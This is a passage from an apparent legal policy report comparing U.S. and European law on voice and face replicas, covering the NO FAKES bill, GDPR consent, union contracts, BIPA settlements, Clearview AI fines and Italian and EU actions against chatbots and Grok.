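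Her other criticisms still apply. Nobody knows what "reasonably specific" will mean. She argues that neither "in audio-visual works" nor promotions for a brand of soda should be specific enough. If judges accept wording that loose, a person's replica could be made to say almost anything. She also suggests requiring that the person who signs have a lawyer, but the committee has not added this.

The union exemption could benefit studios as well as performers. It also removes the limits for children, including court approval, so a young actor would depend on the union's terms and state law for protection.

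The ten-year limit has a large exception. After the licence expires, a licensee may keep using a recording or film that it made under the licence, on the licence's terms. A publisher could not generate a new audiobook in year eleven, but it could go on selling the ones it already had. It could also stockpile recordings before the licence expired. A single phone running ZONOS3-Mini through the last month could make about 720 hours of speech, enough for some seventy books. Only a limit in the licence's description of uses would prevent this, and few narrators would think to ask for one. The same exception applies to a replica of a child, so a film company could still be using a film made with the replica when the child is forty.

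EFF, which opposes the bill, quotes a letter from civil society groups warning that a background actor who signs a release, or someone who clicks through a website's terms, could lose the right to their own face and voice "for years, with federal enforcement behind it" (EFF). The letter is right that the loss could last for years. A click can count as a signature in American law, so the main protection against a licence buried in terms of service is again the phrase "reasonably specific". Such a licence would eventually expire, though, while a sale under Tennessee's law need not.

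In music, the artist's record company can sue too. If a singer has authorised a fan's AI cover, there is no violation, but if she merely enjoys it and does nothing, the label can still sue the fan. The bill also counts anyone who has acquired the power to authorise replicas by licence as a "right holder", so a singer who gave her label an exclusive licence and then released a song in her own cloned voice elsewhere might face the argument that Haelan could have made against the ball players.

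None of these rules would help people who have already signed. The bill creates no liability for conduct under a contract that predates it, so state law would still determine how far a perpetual release from 2022 is enforceable.

Since January 2025, an Illinois law has covered contract clauses that let a replica replace work a person would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. California and New York have similar laws. The Illinois narrator therefore already has some protection against a vague contract, though an employer can make the clause enforceable by describing the uses specifically enough.

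### Taking consent back under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, people have not consented freely if refusing would have harmed them. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent give the example of an employer who asks staff whether they agree to appear in the background while a crew films in their part of the office. Their consent is valid because anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere and no penalty. A background actor who would lose a day's work by refusing a body scan has no comparable alternative.

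A person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company must then stop processing the data and usually has to erase it, but withdrawal does not make its earlier processing unlawful.

Suppose the Dublin narrator lets a publisher clone their voice for twenty audiobooks and regrets it after three. If the publisher relied on consent, the narrator can stop the other seventeen by withdrawing it. The publisher would also have to delete a model fine-tuned on the narrator's voice, since the EDPB regards such a model as personal data.

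The three finished books are a harder case. Nobody can recall the copies that customers have downloaded, but selling more copies is further processing, and the EDPB says a company cannot simply switch to another legal basis when consent fails. The publisher might rely on the GDPR's exception to erasure for freedom of expression. A court would probably let the publisher reclaim any fee for the books it never received, but a contractual penalty for withdrawing consent would be of doubtful validity, because the threat of a penalty makes consent less free.

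A well-advised publisher would avoid these problems by relying on the contract instead of consent. The narrator would then have no consent to withdraw and no right to object, because that right does not apply to processing under a contract. A narrator who simply regretted the deal would be bound by it, but the publisher would still need a new agreement to use the clone in an insurance advertisement, much as Paul Schwartz's limits on transfer would require.

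The right to withdraw is therefore weaker for professional performers than it first appears. That would change if regulators decided that a speaker embedding used for cloning is specially protected biometric data, though this is the less likely reading of the law. Companies would then generally need explicit consent, whatever the contract said, and a performer could end a replica deal by withdrawing that consent in an email. Studios would presumably pay less for a voice replica if they could lose the right to use it halfway through a series.

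Judges may also be reluctant to let people withdraw consent when doing so would cost someone else money. In 2015 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a man who had agreed in writing to appear in his employer's promotional film needed a plausible reason to withdraw his consent after he left the company. The case predates the GDPR, but European courts will face the same conflict when actors try to withdraw from films that companies have already paid for.

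### The Illinois release

BIPA provides no way to withdraw a written release and does not require the person to have had a real choice about signing it. It protects the person after signing by limiting the company's permission to the purpose and period stated in the notice.

The ban on selling or otherwise profiting from biometric identifiers also still applies after a person signs. This matters most when a company fails, as Pay By Touch did before the Act passed. If a voice company such as Lovo went bankrupt while holding Illinois voiceprints, its trustee could not lawfully auction them.

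NO FAKES would not clearly prevent that auction. It keeps a performer's right out of the performer's own bankruptcy, but it has no rule on what happens to a licence when the licensee goes bankrupt. General bankruptcy law and the contract's wording would determine whether a stranger could buy the licence.

### What performers have signed

Performers have gained some protections over their replicas by bargaining together through SAG-AFTRA. During the 2023 actors' strike, the union said that studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and keep the scans forever, which the studios denied. The settlement required consent. If a studio made a replica during an actor's employment and used it in place of that actor in the same film, it had to pay for the days the actor would have worked.

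The union's 2025 contract for advertisements set similar conditions. According to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025), the producer must give a performer a reasonably specific description of the intended use at least 48 hours in advance, and obtain clear written consent in a rider or a separate signed document. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the notice can be shorter if the producer hires the performer less than 48 hours before the job.

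In 2026 the union's members approved a new film and television agreement with 91.4% in favour, as Screen Daily reported. It runs until June 2030 and tightens the rules on replicas. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the agreement also covers synthetic performers, which are wholly generated. Producers state that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film. This is a statement of intention with a wide exception. No right over one's own likeness can address the threat from synthetic performers, because they do not copy any particular person.

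Consent under these agreements binds the performer, even during a strike. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* tells members that if they agreed to a replica before a strike, the producer may keep using it during the strike, but only to the specific extent they agreed. The union says this would not weaken a strike, but it might if replicas became common, because a studio could finish films using replicas of striking actors. A right to withdraw consent would therefore be especially useful to strikers.

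Rothman accepts that union members get better protection, but notes that it doesn't cover non-members, jobs for companies outside the union agreements, or contracts that members signed before they joined. Many actors who sell avatars, the ready-made presenters that advertisers can script, lack this protection.

In 2025 the news agency AFP reported on several people who regretted licensing their likenesses. Adam Coy, an actor in New York, had licensed his face and voice for a year for $1,000. His partner's mother then found videos that showed him claiming to come from the future and warning of disasters. His contract ruled out pornography, alcohol and tobacco, but not videos like these. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found his avatar presented as a doctor and promoting dubious health cures, and said his contract prevented him from having the videos removed. Fleck reports that the American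 actor Scott Jacqmein regretted selling his likeness for an avatar after it appeared in TikTok advertisements.

These cases support Rothman's account better than her older examples do. The permission was too broad, even though nobody stole anything and a one-year licence is far shorter than the ten years that NO FAKES would allow. A strict reading of "reasonably specific" might have helped Coy, but a list of banned subjects will always miss something, and approval of each script would protect an actor much better. Under the bill's exception for finished work, videos that a company made during the year of Coy's licence could stay online indefinitely.

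### Paying for iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It uses a metal sphere called the Orb to photograph people's irises and turn each into a numerical code. World uses the code to check whether someone has already signed up, so that it can issue one digital identity per person. In many countries it has given people cryptocurrency for signing up. The codes are almost certainly biometric data, because their purpose is to single people out. World relied on consent to collect them.

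| Authority | Date | Main reasons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish data protection authority | March 2024 | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and no way to withdraw consent | Temporary ban on scanning |
| Portuguese data protection authority | March 2024 | Similar complaints | 90-day ban on scanning |
| South Korean privacy regulator | September 2024 | Poor information and unlawful transfers abroad | Fine of 1.1 billion won (about $830,000) |
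| Bavarian data protection authority | December 2024 | No adequate way to erase data, and no sufficient legal basis for some of them | Orders to correct both; World appealed |
| Brazilian data protection authority | January 2025 | Payment could distort consent | Ban on paying for scans |
| Kenyan High Court | May 2025 | No proper impact assessment, and consent obtained by inducement | Order to delete the data within seven days |

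The European authorities focused on whether people could change their minds after signing up. This is difficult for World, because its system must keep a record of people who leave to stop them from signing up again. World now splits each iris code into encrypted fragments held by several organisations, and argues that the result is anonymous. If courts accept this, people paid for a scan will have no personal data left to erase, even though the system can still recognise their eyes.

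The Brazilian authority went further and objected to the payments. Brazilian law, like the GDPR, requires consent to be free, and the authority reasoned that payment could interfere with this, especially for people in need. It rejected World's appeal and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais if payments resumed. The Kenyan court took a similar view of tokens that had been worth about $50 when people queued for them in 2023.

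The obvious objection is that such a ban leaves poor people without the money while the company can still collect scans for free. The ban also conflicts with the unions' position. SAG-AFTRA treats payment as a protection, because a studio that must pay for a replica will use it less freely, whereas the Brazilian authority treats payment as a reason to doubt the consent.

Both can be right, because some sellers know much more than others about what they are selling. A union actor is told what the replica will do, has a minimum rate to compare with the offer and can expect other work if they refuse. Someone at an Orb in São Paulo is selling a permanent identifier and cannot know what it will be worth in ten years. Coy was a professional with a written contract and a fee, but he knew roughly as little as the person at the Orb about how the buyer would use what he sold.

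## What BIPA has delivered

Orders from regulators and courts halted World's iris scans in several countries. Illinois has no regulator that enforces BIPA, so people have to sue. They mostly bring class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and most of the large cases have settled before trial. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, cited four of these settlements, of between $35 million and $650 million, in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026).

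| Settlement | Amount | Who could claim | Payment per claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | $650 million | About 6.9 million people in Illinois | About $397 |
| Google Photos, 2022 | $100 million | Illinois residents pictured on the service | About $95 |
| TikTok, 2022 | $92 million | About 89 million US users, 1.4 million of them in Illinois | About $167 in Illinois, $28 elsewhere |
| Instagram, 2023 | $68.5 million | Illinois users since August 2015 | About $30 |
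| Google Workspace for Education, 2025 | $8.75 million | Illinois pupils whose school accounts used voice or face matching | Estimated at $30 to $100 |
| Clearview AI, 2025 | 23% of the company's value, then about $51.75 million | Anyone in the US whose face was in its database | Nothing, after an appeals court overturned the deal |
| Texas and Meta, 2024 | $1.4 billion | Nobody | Nothing; the state gets the money |
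| Texas and Google, 2025 | $1.375 billion | Nobody | Nothing; the state gets the money |

### How the Facebook money was shared

The Facebook case began in 2015 and concerned Tag Suggestions, a feature that measured the faces in uploaded photographs and suggested names for them. The two sides first agreed to settle for $550 million. According to the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), Judge James Donato refused to approve that deal, partly because it heavily discounted the statutory damages and did not seem to require much change from Facebook. The company then added $100 million and made firmer promises.

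About 1.57 million people, or 22% of the class, filed claims in the Facebook settlement, compared with the usual 4% to 9% in consumer class actions. Facebook put notices in users' own news feeds. At a behavioural economist's suggestion, the claims website required anyone who tried to leave without claiming to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to other people.

More than three quarters of the class still received nothing, which left larger payments for the rest. If everyone had claimed, each person would have received about $80. In TikTok's nationwide settlement, only about 1.4% of the class filed claims.

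At $1,000 per class member, Facebook could have owed $6.9 billion, and it paid less than a tenth of that. Judge Donato thought the discount was reasonable because the class could have lost at trial on several points. A jury might have decided that the relevant events took place on servers outside Illinois, or that software working from photographs does not "scan" a face. He also warned that a verdict in the billions might be so disproportionate to the harm that it would violate due process.

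The lawyers received $97.5 million for about 30,000 hours of work, roughly $3,240 an hour and nearly five times their normal rates. An appeals court upheld the award in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Biometric Privacy Deal Nets Attorneys $97.5 Million* (2022). The lawyers had worked for more than five years without knowing whether they would be paid, and their 15% share was low for a class action, although the award looks excessive beside a $397 payment. In the Clearview settlement, the lawyers' share was 39.1%.

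### Texas

Texas has had a biometric privacy law since 2009. Like BIPA, it covers voiceprints and face geometry and requires notice and consent, but the consent need not be written. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. No attorney general did so until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta over the same Facebook feature.

Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion in a settlement that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had accused Google of collecting face scans through Google Photos and voiceprints through its voice assistant.

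These sums are more than twice Facebook's Illinois settlement, but Texas has many more people, so Meta paid about $45 per Texan, against about $51 per Illinois resident. The bigger difference is that Texans whose faces Facebook had measured could not sue or claim any of the money, and had to wait thirteen years for an official to use the law. But the attorney general did not have to persuade a judge that millions of claims belonged together, or spend money finding the people who held them.

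A law that only officials can enforce is also easier to narrow, because it has no private claimants who would lose out and protest. Since January 2026 the Texas law has largely exempted the use of biometric identifiers to develop and train AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual. It would therefore offer little protection to a Texas narrator whose recordings a developer used to train a general voice model.

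### Counting scans or people

The largest sum associated with BIPA is the $17 billion that the fast-food chain White Castle feared it would owe about 9,500 current and former workers if every scan counted as a separate violation. Latrina Cothron, who brought the case, managed a restaurant where employees scanned a finger to see their payslips and use the computers. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled for her in February 2023 by four votes to three.

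That comes to about $1.8 million per worker, or roughly 1,800 scans at $1,000 each. Someone who scanned a finger once a shift would reach that number in about seven years. If the court had counted people instead, the calculation would have been much simpler:

- 9,500 workers × $1,000 for a negligent violation = $9.5 million
- 9,500 workers × $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one = $47.5 million

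A separate recovery for disclosing the prints to an outside company could double these figures. The per-scan total is at least 350 times the per-person total for collection.

The majority acknowledged that its reading could produce "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The August 2024 amendment ended per-scan counting but did not say whether it applied to pending suits, and several trial judges decided that plaintiffs in those suits could still claim per scan.

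*Clay v. Union Pacific* reversed three of those rulings on 1 April 2026. Under Illinois law, an amendment that doesn't specify whether it covers pending cases applies to them if it changes procedure, but not if it changes substantive rights. The appeals judges treated this amendment as procedural because the legislature had rewritten the section on damages without changing companies' duties. McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026) calls the result a victory for companies facing "astronomical exposure".

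A worker whose claim fell from $1.8 million to $1,000 might object that the change was not procedural. The judges answered that the worker had never been certain of the larger sum, because the Illinois Supreme Court had described BIPA damages as discretionary. The amendment says that a person is entitled to "at most" one recovery, which the judges read as a ceiling.

That reasoning could matter more than the end of per-scan counting. A judge who finds a violation might award less than $1,000, or even nothing. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) notes that the ruling strengthens an argument that defendants were already making. BNSF Railway had used it successfully against a verdict for truck drivers who had to scan their fingerprints to enter its rail yards. In 2022 a jury found 45,600 violations, and the judge awarded $5,000 for each, or $228 million. Biometric Update's *BIPA defendants take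 their fates out of courts, Samsung can’t avoid arbitration* reports that he later set the award aside because the jury had wrongly assumed that damages were automatic. The railway then settled for $75 million.

*Clay* does not bind Illinois courts, which have final authority over state law, and it may send more cases to them. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* notes that federal judges may have to reconsider whether they have jurisdiction. An individual suing under state law in federal court generally needs more than $75,000 at stake, which a worker could once reach with 76 scans. Large class actions will mostly stay in federal court because their threshold is $5 million in total. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts still expect *Clay* to lower settlement values.

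### More than a million Alexa users

The best test of BIPA's reach over voices is a case against Amazon. Since October 2017, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, has offered Voice ID, which learns to recognise individual users. People enrol by reading several phrases aloud in the Alexa app, and Amazon compares later commands with what it has learned. This is much closer to traditional voiceprinting than anything a voice-cloning developer does.

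Amazon told users on the enrolment screen that Voice ID would let Alexa learn their voice, and asked them to authorise its "creation, use, improvement, and storage". The plaintiffs say this was inadequate because none of the prompts used the words "voiceprint", "biometric identifier" or "biometric information". They also accuse Amazon of profiting from the voiceprints and disclosing them to outside developers.

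In *Gunderson v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (N.D. Ill. 2025), Judge Franklin Valderrama allowed two users to sue on behalf of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint. About 1.18 million people with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled by June 2023. They all saw essentially the same screen and went through the same process, so a jury can decide questions about the screen and the software once for everyone.

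Amazon's lawyers tried to split the class into individual cases. They commissioned a survey in which about 87% of participants understood from Amazon's disclosures that the company was collecting a biometric voiceprint, and argued that most users had therefore given informed consent. Valderrama replied that this argument concerned who should win, not whether the users could sue together. It may be a good argument at trial. If it is right, the plaintiffs' complaint is mostly about the wording of the disclosures, and it would be hard to defend awarding $1,000 to someone who understood the screen and pressed "agree".

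Amazon also argued that BIPA applies only in Illinois, and that it could not tell where each person was when they spoke. Judge Valderrama agreed that the law is limited to Illinois, but found that Amazon's records could locate users well enough. He did accept Amazon's objection to Michael Gunderson, for whom the case is named, and removed him as a class representative. Gunderson had enrolled in Voice ID three years after the case was filed, so Amazon could argue that he knew exactly what he was agreeing to.

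The class could recover $1.18 billion at $1,000 per member, or $5.9 billion at $5,000. The plaintiffs had hoped to count more than one violation per person, including several for the times Amazon rebuilt all its voice models at once, but *Clay* probably rules out most of that.

Amazon told the court in November 2025 that it would ask for permission to appeal, according to Top Class Actions (2025). A month later, the same appeals court upheld a class of customers who had used Amazon's virtual try-on tool, which shows cosmetics on a picture of the customer's face. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* reports that the judges thought a single tool and a single course of conduct united the customers' claims. The Voice ID claims also share a single tool and course of conduct, so an appeal over the Alexa class would start at a disadvantage. Mealey's *Amazon Pledges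 To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification* (2026) reported in March that Amazon planned to take the try-on ruling to the US Supreme Court.

The Alexa case had not settled by early October 2026. Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025, since updated) gave 29 October as the date for mediation. If the case goes to trial, Amazon's main defence will probably be that Voice ID does not create a voiceprint, as defence lawyers predict in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. A ruling on that question would also affect the suits over voice training and Delgado's case against Meta.

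The class would be a poor model for those training suits in one respect, because Amazon has a list of everyone who enrolled, with their addresses. A developer that scraped podcasts has no such list and cannot easily tell which unnamed speakers live in Illinois.

### Did companies change?

Facebook changed the most. The settlement required it to switch off face recognition for every user who had not opted in, and to delete class members' face templates unless they expressly agreed to let it keep them. A Facebook manager told the court under oath that the new default would apply worldwide. In November 2021 the company shut down the whole system and promised to delete the templates of more than a billion people. BIPA was not the only cause, since Facebook was also under a Federal Trade Commission privacy order and facing widespread criticism, but a case brought under the Illinois law benefited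 people far from Illinois.

Later products suggest that companies have learned to avoid Illinois. When Meta started testing face recognition again in October 2024, to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover hacked accounts, Reuters reported that it left out Illinois and Texas. Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, also left out both states when it introduced a feature that recognises familiar faces in 2025. The law is working in Illinois, because companies that do not want to meet its conditions are not scanning people. But people in Illinois were also left out of a tool for finding fake endorsements, which the narrator in the earlier example needs.

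Companies can also pass the duty to comply to their customers. Loevy & Loevy's *Rogers v. Amazon* (2026), the complaint in one of the voice-training suits, points out that Amazon's cloud terms mention BIPA by name and require business customers to comply with it when they use certain voice and face services. The plaintiffs cite these terms to show that Amazon understood the law. The terms also suggest that some compliance is happening, though customers are responsible for it.

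The Texas settlements are weaker evidence. Meta settled more than two years after it closed Facebook's system, and Google said the claims against it concerned policies it had changed long before. Paying for past conduct may still deter other companies, but neither settlement stopped a product that was still in use.

### Clearview and the state line

Clearview AI's customers once included private companies. In May 2022, the ACLU settled its BIPA case against the firm without obtaining money for the people in Clearview's database. The settlement bars Clearview from giving private parties access to the database unless it complies with BIPA, and requires it to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. A state law therefore changed the company's business nationwide, although Clearview can still scrape photographs and sell searches to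 the police.

The federal class action ended in a financial settlement, in which Clearview promised no further changes. Clearview could not pay a large judgment, so the plaintiffs' lawyers negotiated for the equivalent of 23% of the company, payable if it was sold or listed on the stock market, with 17% of its revenue for a limited period as a fallback. In March 2025, the Northern District of Illinois approved the deal in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* and valued the stake at $51.75 million. Public Citizen, the consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the deal effectively made class members endorse the activity they were suing over, since they would earn more if Clearview grew.

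All eight original class representatives had refused to sign. According to the lead lawyers, some wanted limits on Clearview's conduct instead of money, while others wanted to keep suing until it went bankrupt. The lawyers found four replacements who agreed.

The appeals judges overturned the approval in July 2026 because of how the deal divided the money. Claimants from Illinois would each receive ten shares, those from California, New York or Virginia five, and those from any other state one. Nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would receive one share. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with paying the class in equity or with leaving out an injunction.

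If 1% of adults in each state had claimed, an Illinois claimant would have received about $56 after lawyers' fees, a Californian about $28 and an Ohioan less than $6, for the same act by the same company.

These ratios are also the nearest thing to a market price for the two approaches. The Illinois claims relied on BIPA, while the claims from California, New York and Virginia relied largely on laws against using someone's name or picture commercially, which belong to the ownership approach. Lawyers settling both together valued the BIPA claims at twice as much. The Seventh Circuit thought the BIPA claims might well be worth more but could not judge the exact ratio. It noted that none of the other states' laws specifically targeted biometric data.

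Whether people live in Illinois also determines who can make Clearview stop. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported objectors to the settlement, partly because it included no order limiting the company's conduct. Clearview has since offered opt-outs in states such as California and Virginia when new laws required it, but had not done so in New York, where a biometric bill had passed only the state senate. Europe has instead relied on fines.

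The dispute is back in the trial court, so more than six years after the first suit, nobody in the class has received any money.

### The deterrent after *Clay*

People have continued to sue since *Clay*. In August 2026 a group of customers accused Walmart of illegally collecting their voiceprints (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*). The ruling does little to reduce theoretical damages in cases like Facebook's, where the parties were already calculating them per person. It mainly affects employers who scanned the same workers every day, and even they had not been paying per scan. In 2024 White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, almost exactly the lower per-person figure.

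BNSF paid about $1,600 per affected person and White Castle about $1,000, while Facebook paid only $94. The companies with the largest classes paid the least per person because judges and lawyers hesitate to demand billions. Facebook's $650 million was less than three days of its 2020 revenue. At $94 each, a class of 200,000 people whose voices Google had used for training would cost the company $19 million, far less than it would expect to pay to commission hundreds of thousands of hours of speech.

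Damages probably still deter companies that could easily have asked for consent. A restaurant chain can put a notice and an electronic signature on its staff tablets for almost nothing, and even a small risk of paying $1,000 per employee makes that worthwhile. A developer that scrapes the web has no cheap way to comply, so a rich one may treat damages as a cost of training. A court order to stop using a model or destroy it is a greater threat to such a developer. *Clay* concerned only damages, and judges can still issue those orders.

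## What GDPR enforcement has delivered

A European data protection authority can order a company to stop using people's data, or to delete it, without asking a judge first. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers are stronger than any in BIPA. The authorities have used them most often against Clearview AI, with very little effect.

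### Clearview's unpaid fines

Five authorities have fined Clearview for scraping photographs and measuring the faces in them.

| Authority | Penalty | Orders | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, erase the data, appoint an EU representative | No challenge, no compliance |
| UK, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting, delete the data | Appealed; the case is still open |
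| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | Answer one person's request for their data, stop collecting, delete | No challenge, no compliance |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop collecting, delete | Sent no proof of compliance |
| Netherlands, May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders, with up to €5.1 million more for disobeying them | Filed no objection |

The authorities agreed on almost everything. The Italian authority opened its case after press reports and held that Clearview could not rely on legitimate interests, according to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *Facial recognition* (2022). The Greek case began when one person asked Clearview for their data and was not satisfied with the answer. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, brought the complaint for them, according to the EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022). The EDPB also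 records that the Dutch authority found Clearview had broken the GDPR's special rule on biometric data. That rule fits Clearview much better than it fits a voice-cloning company, because Clearview sells a service that identifies people.

France went furthest in trying to enforce its decision. It gave Clearview two months to comply and received no evidence that it had, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). In April 2023 the authority therefore added €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of delay at the agreed rate of €100,000 a day. Fortune (2024) reported that Clearview's head at the time, Hoan Ton-That, had already said that the company had no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law did not apply to it.

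The EU penalties against Clearview add up to €95.7 million, nearly half the company's value as estimated for its American class settlement. The authorities appear to have collected none of it. The Dutch magazine Computable (2024) reported that the French and Greek authorities had failed to make Clearview pay, and Vlačihová writes in *60 miliard tváří* that the Greek authority did not manage to deliver its decision. Clearview never appointed an EU representative, who would have received such documents. American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so an authority needs assets in Europe to seize, and Clearview seems to have none there.

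Clearview also lost nothing by failing to appeal. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* quotes the Dutch authority's statement that the company can no longer contest the fine, but that has little effect on a company that does not intend to pay.

The Dutch authority then said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Some data protection breaches are crimes under Austrian law, and prosecutors can pursue individuals. This seems more promising than another fine because those individuals may want to visit Europe even if their company does no business there.

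Clearview's database has grown from about 20 billion images in 2022 to more than 60 billion. The GDPR has worked better against Clearview's customers than against the company itself. Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations not to use it, and the company says it serves only agencies outside the EU. The Greek police are therefore unlikely to use Clearview to find a woman in Athens, but an American police force can still search for her face.

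### The British appeal

Clearview contested its fine only in the UK, which has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions, held that the ICO had no power over Clearview because the company worked only for foreign governments. The ICO appealed, and Clearview's general counsel called the appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update.

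On 6 October 2025, the Upper Tribunal mostly agreed with the ICO in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). One of the two points the judges had to settle was whether working for foreign governments puts a private company outside the law altogether. They held that the exclusion Clearview relied on covers only activities that EU countries have kept under their own control, such as their national security, and does not extend to a contractor just because its customers are states.

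The other point was whether Clearview was monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which would bring it under the law even though it has no British office. Clearview says that it matches photographs and does not watch anyone. The judges read "monitoring" broadly, to include software that collects, sorts and stores data so that somebody can later profile a person, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose own processing is only related to monitoring by its customers.

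That reading could cover some AI developers that sell nothing in Europe, but probably not most. A developer that sorts scraped recordings by speaker and keeps the measurements has done much of what the judges described, but it isn't profiling anyone, since it wants the voices only as training material. If it sold the sorted collection to a firm that identifies callers, the narrator in Dublin would have a much stronger argument.

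The ICO welcomed the ruling in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and added in December that Clearview had permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the grounds of appeal, which cover the same two points. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, argues that if Clearview itself monitors people, the nature of its clients is irrelevant.

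Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also says the deletion order could end its business. Presumably this is because a photograph on the web rarely shows which country the person lives in, so to remove all British faces the company would have to check or delete far more than those. Any national order against a worldwide dataset faces this problem, though Clearview created it in this case by collecting people's photographs without asking.

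No judgment had appeared by early December. If the ICO wins, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet considered whether the fine itself, which the ICO imposed more than four years ago, was justified.

### Italy and the chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been the quickest in Europe to act against generative AI. Two of its three main cases concern chatbots rather than faces or voices, but they are the best evidence of what a national regulator can do to a generative product.

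In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the San Francisco company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile adults, and found that the app did not check anyone's age. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million because the company had not identified a legal basis for its processing and had told users too little about it. The age checks Luka had added since 2023 were inadequate. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model.

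At the end of March 2023 the Garante did the same to OpenAI, objecting that the company had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and did not keep children out. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, a fuller explanation of its training, and a form that let people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the training.

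In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Italy therefore obtained more from the temporary order, which led OpenAI to change ChatGPT in 2023, than from a year and a half of investigation.

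The case against Clothoff, an app that makes nude pictures and videos out of ordinary photographs, concerns likeness more directly. In October 2025 the Garante ordered the company behind it, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Anyone could upload a photograph of anyone, including a child, and the app did not check for consent or mark the result as artificial. The Garante did not impose a fine at that stage. Like the orders against Clearview, this one is weak because the company has much less to lose in Italy than OpenAI did. The EU-wide ban on such apps, in force since 2 December 2026, makes the product itself illegal but does not make it easier to enforce the law against its maker.

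### How quickly Grok changed

Grok should have been an easier case because the harm was public, much of it was plainly criminal, and X, which carries the chatbot, has its European headquarters in Dublin. From late December 2025, X's users could reply to a picture and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that ordinary photos posted online were enough. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more.

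| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator, opens an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | X says it has stopped the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing, for all users |
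| 26 January | The Commission opens proceedings under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | French prosecutors search X's Paris office; the ICO opens an investigation |
| 16 February | The Irish Data Protection Commission notifies X of its inquiry |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court orders xAI, which makes Grok, to stop producing such images of people in the Netherlands without consent |

X changed the product itself on 9 and 14 January. By 14 January, Ofcom had been investigating for two days, and Paris prosecutors, who had been investigating X since 2025, had just extended their inquiry to Grok's images. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, British ministers were threatening to do so, and press coverage was heavy. Together these pressures probably explain the changes better than any single regulator's action does. Reporters found that the changes were incomplete, because Grok's separate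 app still produced sexualized images. *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (Chan, 2026) notes that the restrictions did not satisfy European authorities.

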